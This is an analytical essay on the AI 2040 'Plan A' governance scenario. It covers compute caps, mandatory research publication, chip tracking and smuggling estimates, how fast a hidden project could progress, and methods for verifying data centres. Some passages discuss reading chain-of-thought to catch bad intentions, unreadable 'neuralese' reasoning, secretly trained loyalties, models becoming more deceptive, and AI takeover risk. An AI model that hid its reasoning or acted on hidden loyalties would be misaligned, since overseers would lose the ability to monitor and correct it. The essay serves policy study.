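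The rule would slow even an honest company only temporarily, because it caps research at a share of a growing total. World AI compute has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to ashioyajotham's *AI Compute Growth Simulator*, a web page based on Epoch AI's data. If the company's stock grew at that rate, it would reach 2.5 million H100-equivalents in about nine months, and 20% of that is the 500,000 it used for research before the rule. The split is therefore useful mainly as a first step. Congress could pass it without waiting for China, and regulators would get practice at telling research from serving customers.

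### A cap on the total stock, with tradable permits

Another option is to limit how fast the total stock of AI compute grows. Governments would decide how much new compute could come into use each year and auction permits for that amount. Companies could trade the permits, so the chips would go to whoever valued them most, without changing the total. Buteau's *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan, Not a Forecast* explains that in Plan A the auctions cover robots as well as compute, and the proceeds pay for a dividend to citizens.

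Plan A's limit, usually summarised as one doubling a year, applies to economic growth and is enforced through compute permits. Compute grows much faster than that in the early years. The scenario's supplement on compute, as quoted by Forethought, has the world's stock growing by about 0.7 orders of magnitude (fivefold) a year from 2030 to 2033, which is faster than today's growth. From 2034 to 2040 it grows by 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, or at most one doubling. The total increase by 2040 is about 10,000-fold, compared with about 1,000-fold for ten annual doublings.

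A cap on the total stock of chips is hard to evade by relabelling what they are for, because every chip counts regardless of its use. The cap also limits the number of AI workers, and so how quickly people lose their jobs. But it doesn't stop a company from putting its entire allowance into one dangerous training run, so Plan A also needs separate rules for research data centres.

Another difficulty is deciding which chips a limit should cover. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced an export rule that capped how many advanced chips each country in a large group could import. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) puts the cap at roughly 50,000 H100s per country between 2025 and 2027. Weaker chips such as Nvidia's H20 didn't count towards it, however many a country bought. The government has since rescinded the rule, so there is little evidence of how such a cap would work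 in practice.

Consumer chips pose a similar problem on a longer timescale. If production of ordinary computers and games consoles grew enough, someone might gather a dangerous amount of compute without attracting attention. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A would not regulate these chips unless production seemed likely to roughly double from its current level. Governments could then require permits for them too, or have manufacturers redesign them to be useless for training AI.

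### Why Plan A favours larger training runs over new methods

In *AI 2040*, the countries in the agreement try to get most AI progress from larger training runs. Companies may still research new algorithms, but they have to publish what they find, and the governments decide which methods are too dangerous to use.

One reason for this preference is that a hidden project gains nothing from a bigger legal data centre but may gain a great deal from a better algorithm. The scenario's supplement on openness, the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, concedes that protecting algorithms from a determined government is incredibly difficult. Its main defence is to have fewer new algorithms to steal.

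The other reason is that larger versions of familiar systems are probably easier to keep safe than new designs. Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People and other AI systems can read it for signs of bad intentions, although it may not show everything. A new design might instead reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that nobody can read directly. That might make a smaller model more capable, but its overseers would lose one of their best sources of evidence. Forethought, which criticises Plan A on other grounds, agrees that this is a big advantage of relying on compute.

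### What developers publish and what stays private

Plan A requires developers to publish everything but the weights, a rule called total research transparency. Under the *Transparency Plan*, inference data centres serve customers using approved models. Most conversations stay as private as they are now, but companies must log risky uses such as designing chip-making equipment or studying dangerous pathogens. All training and experiments take place in research data centres, which the companies still own and run. American and Chinese monitors check that the companies record everything they do there.

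The records go into two internal databases. The first contains the weights, the activations (the numbers that pass through a network as it runs), and some of the training data and settings. No human may look inside it, not even the company's staff. The second contains everything else, such as code, prompts and the reasoning that AI systems write out. Anyone may request material from the second database, and whatever leaves the site also goes into a free public archive. Members of the public can also buy compute inside the research data centre and run experiments on a half-trained model, as the company's employees can.

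To make stealing weights harder, the plan limits all outgoing information to about one megabyte per second and auctions that bandwidth. The limit protects large models much better than small ones. At one byte per weight, copying out a model with ten trillion weights would take almost four months, but a model with one trillion would take less than twelve days. A thief would also have to outbid everyone else for the bandwidth and disguise the weights as something harmless, since a copy of every transfer becomes public.

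The *Transparency Plan* compares this arrangement with three alternatives that are more secretive. In "filtered transparency", researchers work inside a secure site and go home afterward, but only redacted reports leave the site. In "algorithmic security", the researchers and auditors have to stay inside as well. The last option is to ban large-scale AI research, which leaves no new methods to protect.

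| Arrangement | How methods get out | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Developers publish nearly everything at once | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Redacted reports, and researchers' memories | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Spying, or messages hidden in permitted transfers | About 14% |
| No large-scale research | Nothing new to leak | Not applicable |

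These figures are very rough guesses, and the people who made them say they are not security experts. The first figure is below 100% presumably because some progress consists of huge datasets, which would stay private. If legal research improves algorithms a thousandfold, and the percentages apply to orders of magnitude, hidden projects would gain a factor of about 100 under full publication, 26 under filtered transparency and less than 3 under algorithmic security. Redacting reports helps somewhat, but the large reduction comes only from confining the researchers, perhaps for years, and few good ones seem likely to agree to that.

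### The case for publishing

A company's methods are now one of its main advantages over competitors, so it has a strong reason to look for better ones in secret. If it had to publish them immediately, most of that reason would disappear. The *Transparency Plan* gives the example of neuralese, which is model reasoning that people can't read. Many researchers would prefer to keep reasoning readable, but each company has an incentive to explore neuralese in case a rival does. If companies had to publish everything, they could all see that no rival was trying it. A company that went ahead anyway would make its own models harder to monitor and then have to share the benefit with its competitors.

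Publication would also let outsiders check safety cases, which are structured arguments that a particular AI system is safe enough to build or use. At present, the people best able to judge a safety case usually work for the company that wrote it. Governments could ask rival companies to review safety cases, which would help, but those companies also have an interest in avoiding strict rules for the whole industry. Full publication would let academics, nonprofits and foreign researchers look for mistakes too, and would let more of them do alignment research on the latest models.

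Cotra's account of METR's work in Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* suggests that the present difficulty is serious. METR was gathering information from AI companies for a report on the risk of losing control of AI. Its staff could only send the companies questions with an obvious connection to misalignment, and couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact whatever they liked. For months only a small group within METR could discuss all of the material, and many new considerations came up once its staff could talk to more people.

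Cotra thinks that full publication would also make enforcement almost trivial, since outsiders could see what a company was doing. A rule could then be fairly vague, because informed people would notice when someone violated its spirit. This may be a little optimistic, as a research data centre would generate far more logs than people could read. AI systems would have to do much of the checking, and they would need to be trustworthy themselves.

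Publication would help rivals catch up. It would also make it harder for a company to train a secret loyalty into a model, because outsiders could inspect the training process for every frontier system.

Transparency has drawbacks even if nothing dangerous leaks. The *Transparency Plan* warns of safety theatre, in which companies avoid research that could make their models look bad, because they couldn't hide the results. It also expects opposition from leading AI companies and much of the US executive branch. Cotra writes that governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and that the United States would give up much of its lead over China. She expects at most a more limited system of outside auditing.

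### Whether publication would slow research at all

Ending secrecy removes the motive of having an algorithm that competitors lack, but it may give researchers more reason to invent algorithms, because they like to publish. DeepMind and the early OpenAI let researchers publish partly to attract good people. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040*, one critic pointed out that Google gave away the transformer, the network design on which OpenAI and Anthropic later built their success. Another argued that being first would still have some value even if everyone could copy the method soon afterwards.

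Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, found the point about researchers' motives compelling when a podcast host raised it. A participant in the same discussion quotes Dean as conceding that the "load-bearing part" of the slowdown in algorithms has to come from regulation. So although publication helps regulators see what is happening, they still have to judge new methods and stop the dangerous ones.

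That would be hard, as another participant illustrated with a short story. An Indian company publishes a paper about a dataset that makes its AI more pleasant to use. Some academics suspect that the model has also become smarter, although the standard tests don't show it, and complain that the paper is too vague to reproduce. The American regulator has 200 staff, who are also handling unrelated complaints about bias and underwater data centres harming fish. By the time it contacts its Indian counterpart, companies in Europe and America have probably copied the technique. A month later, a report suggests that models may be becoming more deceptive, but the president is busy with a foreign war. The participant doubts that this kind of regulation could slow progress by more than a factor of two, and expects the companies and countries most willing to bend the rules to gain an advantage.

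Total research transparency would solve one problem in this story. The academics would not depend on a vague paper, because they could request the code and training records and run their own experiments on the model. It would not solve the harder problem, which is that nobody in the story knows whether the dataset is dangerous until after it has spread.

Governments would also have to agree on each ban. In one scene of *AI 2040*, the American president and Xi Jinping argue and threaten each other until Xi agrees to ban a practice if the United States does too. In general, a practice is banned if most nations, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this makes the agreement little more than a way for governments to put well-informed pressure on each other. The objection seems largely right, though well-informed pressure is probably better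 than uninformed pressure. Negotiators could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance on how to settle disputes, and by pausing the use of a new method until any dispute about it is settled.

### What hidden projects and open models could gain

Anything that developers publish is also available to people outside the agreement. The *Transparency Plan* accepts this and argues that bad regulation is a bigger danger than hidden projects. In the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one of the scenario's authors estimated that a hidden project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal, and roughly a 10% chance of reaching top-expert level undetected before 2040. The same author estimated a 50% chance that the deal would collapse or seriously weaken by then. If those estimates are roughly right, it makes sense to accept some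 leaks in return for better rules.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are a harder problem. One participant in the forum discussion worried that newly published techniques might make existing open models dangerously capable. The argument about scarce chips is weaker here, because improving a finished model can take far less compute than training a new one. Governments could require developers to delay publishing techniques that work on existing open models, but that would move the plan towards filtered transparency.

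One forum critic expects a training method that needs far less compute, which would be even worse. The author who supplied the numbers above thinks such breakthroughs are rare. People have long thought about more brain-like designs without success, and Plan A gives no obvious reason for them to succeed sooner. But if a breakthrough did arrive, Plan A could make the consequences worse. Ordinary algorithmic progress would have been held back and the world would have far more compute, so a sudden breakthrough would make more difference than it would today.

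The critic who expects such a method wants governments to control the knowledge itself, mainly to slow the research. Only researchers with security clearances could work with advanced methods, and passing them on would be a serious crime. Chinese officials would always be present in American laboratories, and American officials in Chinese ones. The critic cites the restrictions on radar and nuclear weapons research as precedents.

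An author of *AI 2040* replied that such restrictions would have some benefits but would make it harder for the public to assess AI risks. Another participant said that if researchers in this secret system discovered a cheap way to build superintelligence, both governments would know, and each could use it without the other finding out. The critic admitted that this would still be very bad, and hoped mainly for delay. Secrecy would keep the method away from terrorists and small companies, but it would give the two governments that matter most a strong temptation to cheat.

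The parties also cannot undo the publication of an algorithm, though they can destroy the new data centres if the agreement fails. Forethought notes that if the deal collapsed and the parties destroyed the data centres, China would return to its old disadvantage in compute but keep the latest algorithms, and most likely the latest chip technology too. Companies could also have accumulated published methods that the governments had banned, and a country that left the agreement could start using all of them at once.

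It would therefore be sensible to begin with filtered transparency and publish more as governments gain confidence, since published information can't be made secret again. The drawback is that outside checking would be weakest at the start, when governments are deciding most of the rules.

### Restricting chips and letting algorithms advance

The main rival design reverses Plan A's choice. Governments would stop or sharply limit the construction of data centres and chip factories, and let AI improve slowly through better algorithms. One version is the Lightcone staff member's proposal to gain 15 to 30 years by restricting compute. Forethought makes the fullest case for this design, based on what it calls "dry tinder", the chips and unused methods that would feed an intelligence explosion if the deal broke down.

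On Forethought's figures, Plan A increases the world's compute about 100-fold by 2033 and about another 100-fold by 2040. If ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast, one that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Even with Kokotajlo's lower guess of three times as fast, it would take only four or five days in 2040. Without the extra chips, a shortage of compute might hold research back enough to prevent an explosion altogether. Forethought therefore thinks that Plan A could raise the risk of an AI takeover if the risk was fairly low to begin with, though someone who expects disaster by default has much less to lose.

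Restricting chips would also be easier for regulators than restricting algorithm research, because inspectors could check physical objects such as chips and factories without needing to understand subtle research on training data.

Relying on algorithms for nearly all progress has two disadvantages. Algorithms leak more easily than any other input, and developers might adopt neuralese sooner to get more from their limited hardware. Forethought suggests favouring methods that work only at very large scale, and designing software and chips together so that the software runs badly on other chips. Both would help, although a government with good engineers might eventually be able to adapt the software.

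One forum participant would go much further and dismantle the chip supply chain. Governments would destroy many existing chips, the factories that make them and the lithography machines those factories need. The participant estimates that if the agreement then failed, rebuilding the industry and training frontier models again would take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to negotiate a new agreement. An author of *AI 2040* said this was plausibly at least as good as Plan A, but worried that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would matter far more if nobody else had many. The participant replied that most chips fail after about five years of use, so the project would need a secret supply of new ones, and that even a very capable AI would struggle to take over without large numbers of robots and data centres.

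Forethought leans towards restricting chips first, largely because that choice is easier to reverse. If algorithms prove too hard to control, governments can allow more data centres, though building them takes time. If they have already allowed a hundredfold increase in compute, persuading companies and voters to destroy it would be extremely difficult. This argument is persuasive about chips but leaves out the same problem with algorithms, since methods that spread in the meantime can't be withdrawn. A cautious agreement would probably restrict both at first, and allow more compute only after inspectors had shown that they could account for the chips already in use.

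## Finding the chips and estimating what a hidden project could do

Governments can't limit computing power without knowing where it is. Plan A would have them track AI chips from the factory to declared data centres, meaning sites that their owners have reported and the other side can inspect. They would miss some chips, so the plan also depends on estimating what a hidden project could do with them.

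### From the factory to the declared data centre

New chips are the easiest to control because only a few companies design AI chips, chiefly Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, and only a few factories can make them, such as TSMC's in Taiwan, Intel's in the US and SMIC's in China. In Alexander's *Introducing Plan A*, the US and Chinese governments would tell these companies to supply only licensed customers, and would send inspectors to check. A secret factory for the most advanced chips is unlikely, because a single Dutch company makes the lithography machines they require, though SMIC has produced AI chips without those machines. Dishonest reporting by a known factory is a bigger worry. Some of the chips on every wafer are faulty, and a factory could report a few working chips as faulty and keep them, so inspectors would have to watch the testing as well as the shipments.

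For chips already sold, governments would start with sellers' and buyers' records. Under the scenario's thresholds, given in *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $100 million, declare them first. Within a year, the search covers every company holding more than 0.001% of the world's AI compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. A government that wanted to hide 500,000 H100-equivalents would need to split them among about 180 companies, each just under that threshold. That is a lot of front companies, but a large state could probably set them up.

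Sales records can be falsified or incomplete. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, describes Chinese chip sellers who use shell companies abroad and relabel shipments as tea or toys. In the scenario, investigators cannot trace about 1% of compute sales to a final location, mostly because smugglers didn't record their customers or owners had taken the chips out of service.

Large sites can be found without records. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 500,000 of them would draw about 700 megawatts, as much as a medium-sized power station produces. Satellite images can show the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. In the scenario, these images reveal half of the untraceable 1%, and the governments offer money and amnesty to anyone who reports the rest. But newer chips do more work per watt, so by 2029 the same computing power might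 need only 200 megawatts. If the chips were split among twenty sites, each site would draw ten megawatts and could pass for a factory or an ordinary data centre. Splitting them up would make large training runs harder but would affect small experiments less.

Once the two governments have found the chips, they have the owners move them to declared data centres, where each government can monitor what the other does. The main gap at this stage is chips that owners report as broken, lost or scrapped, because a serial number proves little unless an inspector sees the chip or its remains.

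Software could also help check where chips are. A trusted server sends a chip a signed message and times the reply. Since signals can't travel faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September report from a research centre at Georgetown University, assesses the costs and usefulness of such location checks for enforcing American export controls. These checks would also be useful in a treaty, mainly for chips that stay connected. If a smuggler unplugs a chip, the lack of a reply is a warning, but it doesn't show where the chip went.

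The last step is to check that the number of chips made, minus the number destroyed, equals the number in declared sites. Two recent cases show that such comparisons can be useful even without a treaty. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia's own count of the company's sites came to about 86,000, according to figures quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

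Neither gap proves smuggling, since goods can be in storage and customs offices classify them differently. Reconciliation also can't be very exact. A 1% error in a world total of 200 million H100-equivalents is two million, four times the size of the hidden project in *AI 2040*.

### Smuggled chips and hidden chips

The smuggling of restricted American chips into China is the best test of how much a system based on sales records misses. In April, Epoch AI estimated with 90% confidence that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's. Smuggled chips would make up about a fifth of China's compute at the bottom of the range and more than half at the top.

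Epoch AI's researchers reached these figures in two ways. They first added up the chips that indictments and news reports described as diverted or missing, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases dominate that total: Megaspeed and an alleged scheme in which employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of equipment. The researchers then adjusted for allegations that may be false and for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. They also multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell, which gave about 700,000.

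The two results are close, but their inputs are uncertain. The researchers assume, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that investigators have detected about a quarter of the diversion, with a range of 10% to 80%. The number of chips sold per seller could be anywhere from about 200 to 12,000 a year. Earlier estimates by CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk were somewhat lower, with ranges that overlap Epoch AI's. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate of more than 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025, close to Epoch AI's median of 466,000 physical chips. That median is equivalent to 660,000 H100s because many of the chips were more powerful than an H100.

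Smugglers conceal chips from American export officials, but selling those chips is legal in China, and the Chinese government could order their owners to declare them under an agreement. A hidden project could also use chips that Huawei made or that a Chinese company bought legally. The figure of 660,000 is therefore not an estimate of the size of a hidden project. Smuggling matters mainly because it shows which kinds of records fail, and because a government that wanted to hide chips could hire experienced smugglers.

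Evidence published since Epoch AI's report suggests that smuggling continues. In *Covert Compute*, a report for the investigative nonprofit C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, trade data and company registrations to trace likely routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. In November, Moon (2026) reported in *Bloomberg details web of Chinese AI companies with smuggled NVIDIA chips* that journalists had found evidence of a network of Chinese companies smuggling Nvidia chips.

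A few days later, Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reported that researchers had found traces of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models. This method might be valuable to inspectors because it doesn't depend on sales records. But they probably couldn't use it alone to determine whether a developer used the chips in China or rented them abroad.

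Chinese companies commonly rent chips and use them remotely. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that these chips and smuggled chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. Epoch AI's figures leave out rented chips, and renting is generally legal. Rented chips pose a different problem for a treaty because inspectors can easily find them but may not know who is using them.

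Outsiders produced most of this evidence without the power to demand records, which is mildly encouraging. Inspectors who could compare factory, customs and company records from both countries would presumably do much better. But investigators often learned of shipments months or years later, and under an agreement, a hidden project could already have its chips by the time inspectors discovered the shipments.

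American officials have the least access to the records of China's own factories. IFP, another Washington think tank, put their output at 1–4% of American production in 2025 and 1–2% in 2026, and expected no Huawei chip to match Nvidia's H200 before the last quarter of 2027. But even an industry this small could supply a hidden project. If the world added 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028 and Chinese factories made 1–2% of them, a hidden project of 500,000 would need between a quarter and a half of that year's Chinese output. Diverting that much would be hard to conceal once inspectors were at the factories, but fairly easy before then.

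### What the percentages are shares of

According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project estimates that its methods would locate 98.5% of existing chips. Kokotajlo's figure of about 99% is instead the share of AI compute in sites large enough for governments to require a declaration. Owners of smaller sites, such as a university with a few racks, may still be willing to report their chips. In the scenario, each government is confident by the end of 2029 that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute.

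Alexander also writes that the United States could be confident that 98.5% of China's chips were in declared sites, which would leave up to 1.5% elsewhere. The scenario's supplement on hidden projects, "Covert AI Projects", estimates that a competent Chinese effort could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the US unambiguous evidence. The upper figure is close to 1.5%, but it is a share of the world's compute rather than China's, which makes a large difference. A reader quotes the supplement's estimate in the discussion under the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* suggestions for further work, a list of open questions from July 2026.

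If 660,000 H100-equivalents were 3% of the world's compute and a third of China's, China had about 9% of the world's. Hiding 1.4% of the world's chips would then mean hiding about 16% of China's, so the supplement's estimate could hold even if inspectors missed that much of China's stock. The United States has far more chips, so it could hide the same number by diverting a much smaller fraction of its stock.

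The supplement's range also assumes that China starts diverting chips one year before the deal. A government that took the idea seriously earlier could start earlier, and the AI Futures Project published its plan about three years before the scenario's agreement begins. This is a drawback of negotiating in public, though it is hard to see how two governments could avoid it.

### From fewer chips to slower progress

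The hidden Chinese project in the scenario has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and AI developers use roughly half of those for research. The hidden project therefore has 1/400 of the world's AI compute and 1/200 of the compute used for AI research, a comparison one of the scenario's authors made in the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement. The second ratio matters more, since chips that serve customers do little to speed up research.

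The figure of 200 million is a forecast. Epoch AI's numbers imply a stock of about 22 million at the end of 2025, which would have to slightly more than double each year to reach 200 million. The stock has recently grown faster than that. If that continues, a hidden project of fixed size would be further behind, although there would also be more chips to steal.

A project with fewer chips can run fewer experiments and, once AI research is automated, fewer automated researchers. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that having a tenth of the compute makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% confidence interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

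If the same relationship holds at every scale, a project with *r* times less compute is about *r*^0.78 times slower, since 10^0.78 is about 6. With 200 times less compute, it is about 62 times slower. The table applies this to three sizes of hidden project. The smallest is the scenario's. The middle one is the supplement's median estimate of how much compute China could divert, including any that is later detected. The largest is 1.5% of the world's stock, which is what remains after Alexander's 98.5%.

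| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of world stock | Research compute elsewhere, as a multiple | Years to do one year's work (if a tenth of the compute is 3.5, 6 or 8 times slower) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 200 | 18, 62 or 120 |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 67 | 10, 26 or 44 |
| 3 million | 1.5% | 33 | 7, 15 or 24 |

The central figure in the last row fits Alexander's report that a hidden project would need somewhat more than a decade. The first row's estimate of 62 years is much longer than anyone involved seems to expect. One reader of the scenario calculated that the hidden project in it would reach top-expert level around 2043 and superintelligence around 2044, about 14 years after the slowdown is fully in place.

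Two simplifications probably explain most of the difference. The table assumes that the hidden project gets no help from other people's research, and it compares the project with all AI developers combined, although no single company has all of their chips. One of the scenario's authors estimates that the project would have one-thirtieth of the leading companies' compute, and with that figure the same formula gives 14 years.

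### Why one year of work might take more than ten

The reader who worked out those dates couldn't see why the hidden project would need more than ten years. In the scenario, companies that raced without a deal would build superintelligence in about 2031, and the slowdown takes full effect in early 2030, so the project seems to have only a year of work left. It can also read about most of what everyone else learns, because developers publish nearly all their methods during the slowdown.

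The author replied that the one-year figure assumes enormous amounts of compute, which the hidden project lacks, though he agreed that leaks of algorithms matter too. With much less compute, the project could take far longer even if it had excellent algorithms. Whether it would take ten years or three depends on several assumptions. In its list of further work, the team says that its members had different intuitions about hidden projects and that the analysis could improve a lot.

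The assumed effect of compute on speed is the easiest assumption to test in the table. For the scenario's own project, the estimate ranges from 18 to 120 years across the confidence interval for that effect. A modest error in the estimated effect of a tenfold difference in compute becomes larger when the difference is 200-fold. The team attributes most of its uncertainty to not knowing how fast software is improving now. Better data from AI companies could reduce that uncertainty.

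Published algorithms may matter even more. To make up for having 200 times fewer chips, a hidden project would need the compute required for a given result to halve between seven and eight times. If it could use every improvement, it would catch up with the research capacity of 2029 in about five years at Epoch AI's central rate, or about ten if the agreement halved the rate of algorithmic progress. Some improvements work only in huge training runs, so catching up would probably take longer. Still, this rough calculation suggests that a hidden project would need ten years only if governments slow algorithmic progress, and it is unclear whether they can.

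A single breakthrough could shorten the time further. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* imagines a company finding a way for AI to learn on the job from small amounts of data, which would be "a huge gift" to hidden projects once it became public. Another critic compares chips with the human brain, which by one uncertain estimate performs about a million billion operations a second, roughly as many as a single H100. On that estimate, 1.5 million H100-equivalents could do the work of more than a million brains if anyone found algorithms as efficient as the brain's.

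The reply was that this is a reason to hold algorithms back, as Plan A does. The critic then asked what would stop a hidden project from developing methods that everyone else had agreed not to use. A shortage of chips would slow the project but not stop it.

The starting point seems to be the most fragile assumption. The reader who questioned the dates also asked why the hidden project couldn't begin with the best legal models and "just have to finish the last mile". By the middle of the 2030s, those models are at top-expert level. If someone stole the weights of one, the final step to superintelligence, which takes two months in the scenario, would take longer in a hidden project. Using the table's central factors, it would take about ten years with 500,000 H100-equivalents, four and a half years with 1.5 million, and two and a half years with 3 million. Under the most pessimistic of the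 three assumptions about how compute affects speed, even the smallest project would need only about three years and could finish well before 2040.

The plan therefore needs very good protection for model weights and a good count of chips. In the scenario, the parties become confident in their defences quickly enough to resume development in January 2030. The AI Futures Project says that this date isn't essential, because the parties could stay paused for longer, but that they eventually need to agree on whether theft is possible. They also need to limit distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of a better one. A hidden project might do that through an ordinary customer account without stealing any weights.

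These times also assume that nobody finds the project. The author thinks inspectors or spies would very likely detect one of this size, though he is less sure of that than of the later stages of the plan. He expects that by 2040, reliable lie detectors and AI systems that can audit a site without revealing its secrets will establish whether a hidden project exists. One scenario author puts the chance of such lie detectors at about two-thirds by the time AI reaches top-expert level, so the plan can't count on them.

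Chips also wear out. If most fail after about five years, a project that ran for ten would have to get replacements from factories where inspectors had already been working for years. A project that needed only three years could use the chips it had hidden at the start.

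## Checking what declared data centres are doing

Even if inspectors find nearly every AI chip, a government can cheat with the chips it has declared. If China still had about 9% of the world's AI compute in 2029, or 18 million H100-equivalents, misusing just under 3% of that would give it as much computing power as the hidden project in *AI 2040*. Misusing declared chips would also be easier than running a hidden project, since declared chips already have buildings, electricity and staff.

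Each government therefore has to show the other that its declared chips do only permitted work, without revealing its companies' model weights or their customers' data. Neither government can trust hardware that the other supplied. Total research transparency would ease the secrecy problem only a little, since the weights and most customers' conversations would still be private.

### Six layers of checks

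*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance without the others. The paper draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews, and covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so small users would be left alone.

| Layer | How it works | Main strength | Main weakness |
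|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip functions | The chip logs its activity or proves which software it is running | Most detailed view of the work | Requires trust in the chip's supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work | Engineers can add them to existing chips | The strongest versions need new hardware next to the chips |
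| Analog sensors | Meters measure power use, and secure computers check that the declared work adds up to the total | Engineers can add them to existing chips | Several technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how well people lie, and governments could abuse better lie detectors |
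| National intelligence | Spy agencies collect their own evidence | A country can do it alone | Adversarial, and hard for third parties to confirm |

If each of the six layers had a 50% chance of catching a violation, and the layers were independent, together they would catch it about 98% of the time. But they are unlikely to be fully independent. A government that controls the guards at a data centre could tamper with the taps and the sensors at the same time, and one that hires only loyal staff weakens both whistleblowing and interviews.

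Baker and colleagues proposed a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but they expect that, until engineers make substantial progress, a determined state could get around the three technical layers. The other three layers could start much sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work.

### Why neither side can trust the chips

The best place to monitor a chip's work is on the chip itself, and some of the technology needed to do this exists. Many processors, including Nvidia's H100, have an enclave, a sealed area that even the machine's owner can't look into. The enclave can also give outsiders a signed statement of which software it is running.

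In August, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute evaluated Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model inside an enclave. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the parties approved the code before the encrypted test questions and model weights went in, and that both stayed confidential during the test. This is close to what a treaty needs, but the enclave was Google's and the testers were willing to rely on it. A Chinese inspector would have to trust that no American chip designer had secretly compromised its hardware for the US government.

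Enclaves also have more ordinary weaknesses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that attackers can sometimes learn an enclave's secrets from its power use or timing. If the encryption method built into the hardware becomes obsolete, the owner has to replace the hardware. The paper says enclaves on AI chips need more research before regulators or treaty inspectors could depend on them.

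Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, is more pessimistic. Cankaya, who works on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks researchers should largely stop trying to make a complex chip that two rival states would both trust. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build such electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A factory can sabotage a chip by slightly changing its chemical composition, and the change would be very hard to find even with an electron microscope. Cankaya would instead have each government use its own computers and compare the results.

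### Recording everything and checking a sample

Cankaya's design is the leading proposal for the near term, mainly because it works with existing chips. It relies on hashes, which are short cryptographic fingerprints of data. Changing one letter of a file completely changes its hash, and nobody has a practical way to reconstruct the file from the hash. The inspecting government can therefore hold a fingerprint of everything that happened in a data centre without being able to read any of it.

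1. Engineers place a group of AI servers behind a few monitored cables. A network tap on each cable copies whatever passes through, such as users' questions and the model's answers.
2. The tap computes a hash for each batch of data and sends only the hashes to the inspecting government. The operator keeps the data on site, along with a list of what each batch was for.
3. Later, the inspecting government picks some hashes at random. The operator has to bring the matching data to a small, isolated group of computers inside the data centre.
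4. These computers confirm that the data match the hashes. They then run the declared model on the same inputs to see whether it gives the same outputs, and check that both the model and the work were allowed.
5. If everything matches, the computers release little more than a confirmation. If something doesn't match, they point to the suspicious hashes and an investigation begins.

The operator can't invent an innocent history afterwards, because the inspecting government already has the hashes.

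The isolated group contains at least three sets of computers, including one chosen by the operator, one by the inspecting government and one by a third party. All the sets receive the same data, and nothing leaves the group unless their outputs match. Each set can use ordinary AI chips for the heavy calculations, controlled by a much simpler computer. The simple computer gives the AI chips the inputs but not the recorded answer, so a compromised chip can't just copy it.

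The operator also needs to know that the inspectors' taps send out only hashes. A splitter on the outgoing optical fibre gives the operator an exact copy of the signal to compare with its own calculation. The simplest splitter is strands of glass fused together, which both sides can examine under a microscope. The operator then receives and retransmits the signal, which removes anything hidden in its timing or brightness, and the inspectors use another splitter to confirm that the hashes haven't changed.

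Recomputation works only if the same inputs give the same outputs. AI chips round numbers, and the rounding errors depend on the order of the calculations, so repeating a run can give slightly different outputs even when the operator has been honest. This problem is becoming easier to solve. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, report that runs already match to the last bit when the hardware, the software and the grouping of requests are the same. They add that DeepSeek has released software that gives identical results even when the grouping changes, apparently with little loss of speed. Operators would have to log all these settings.

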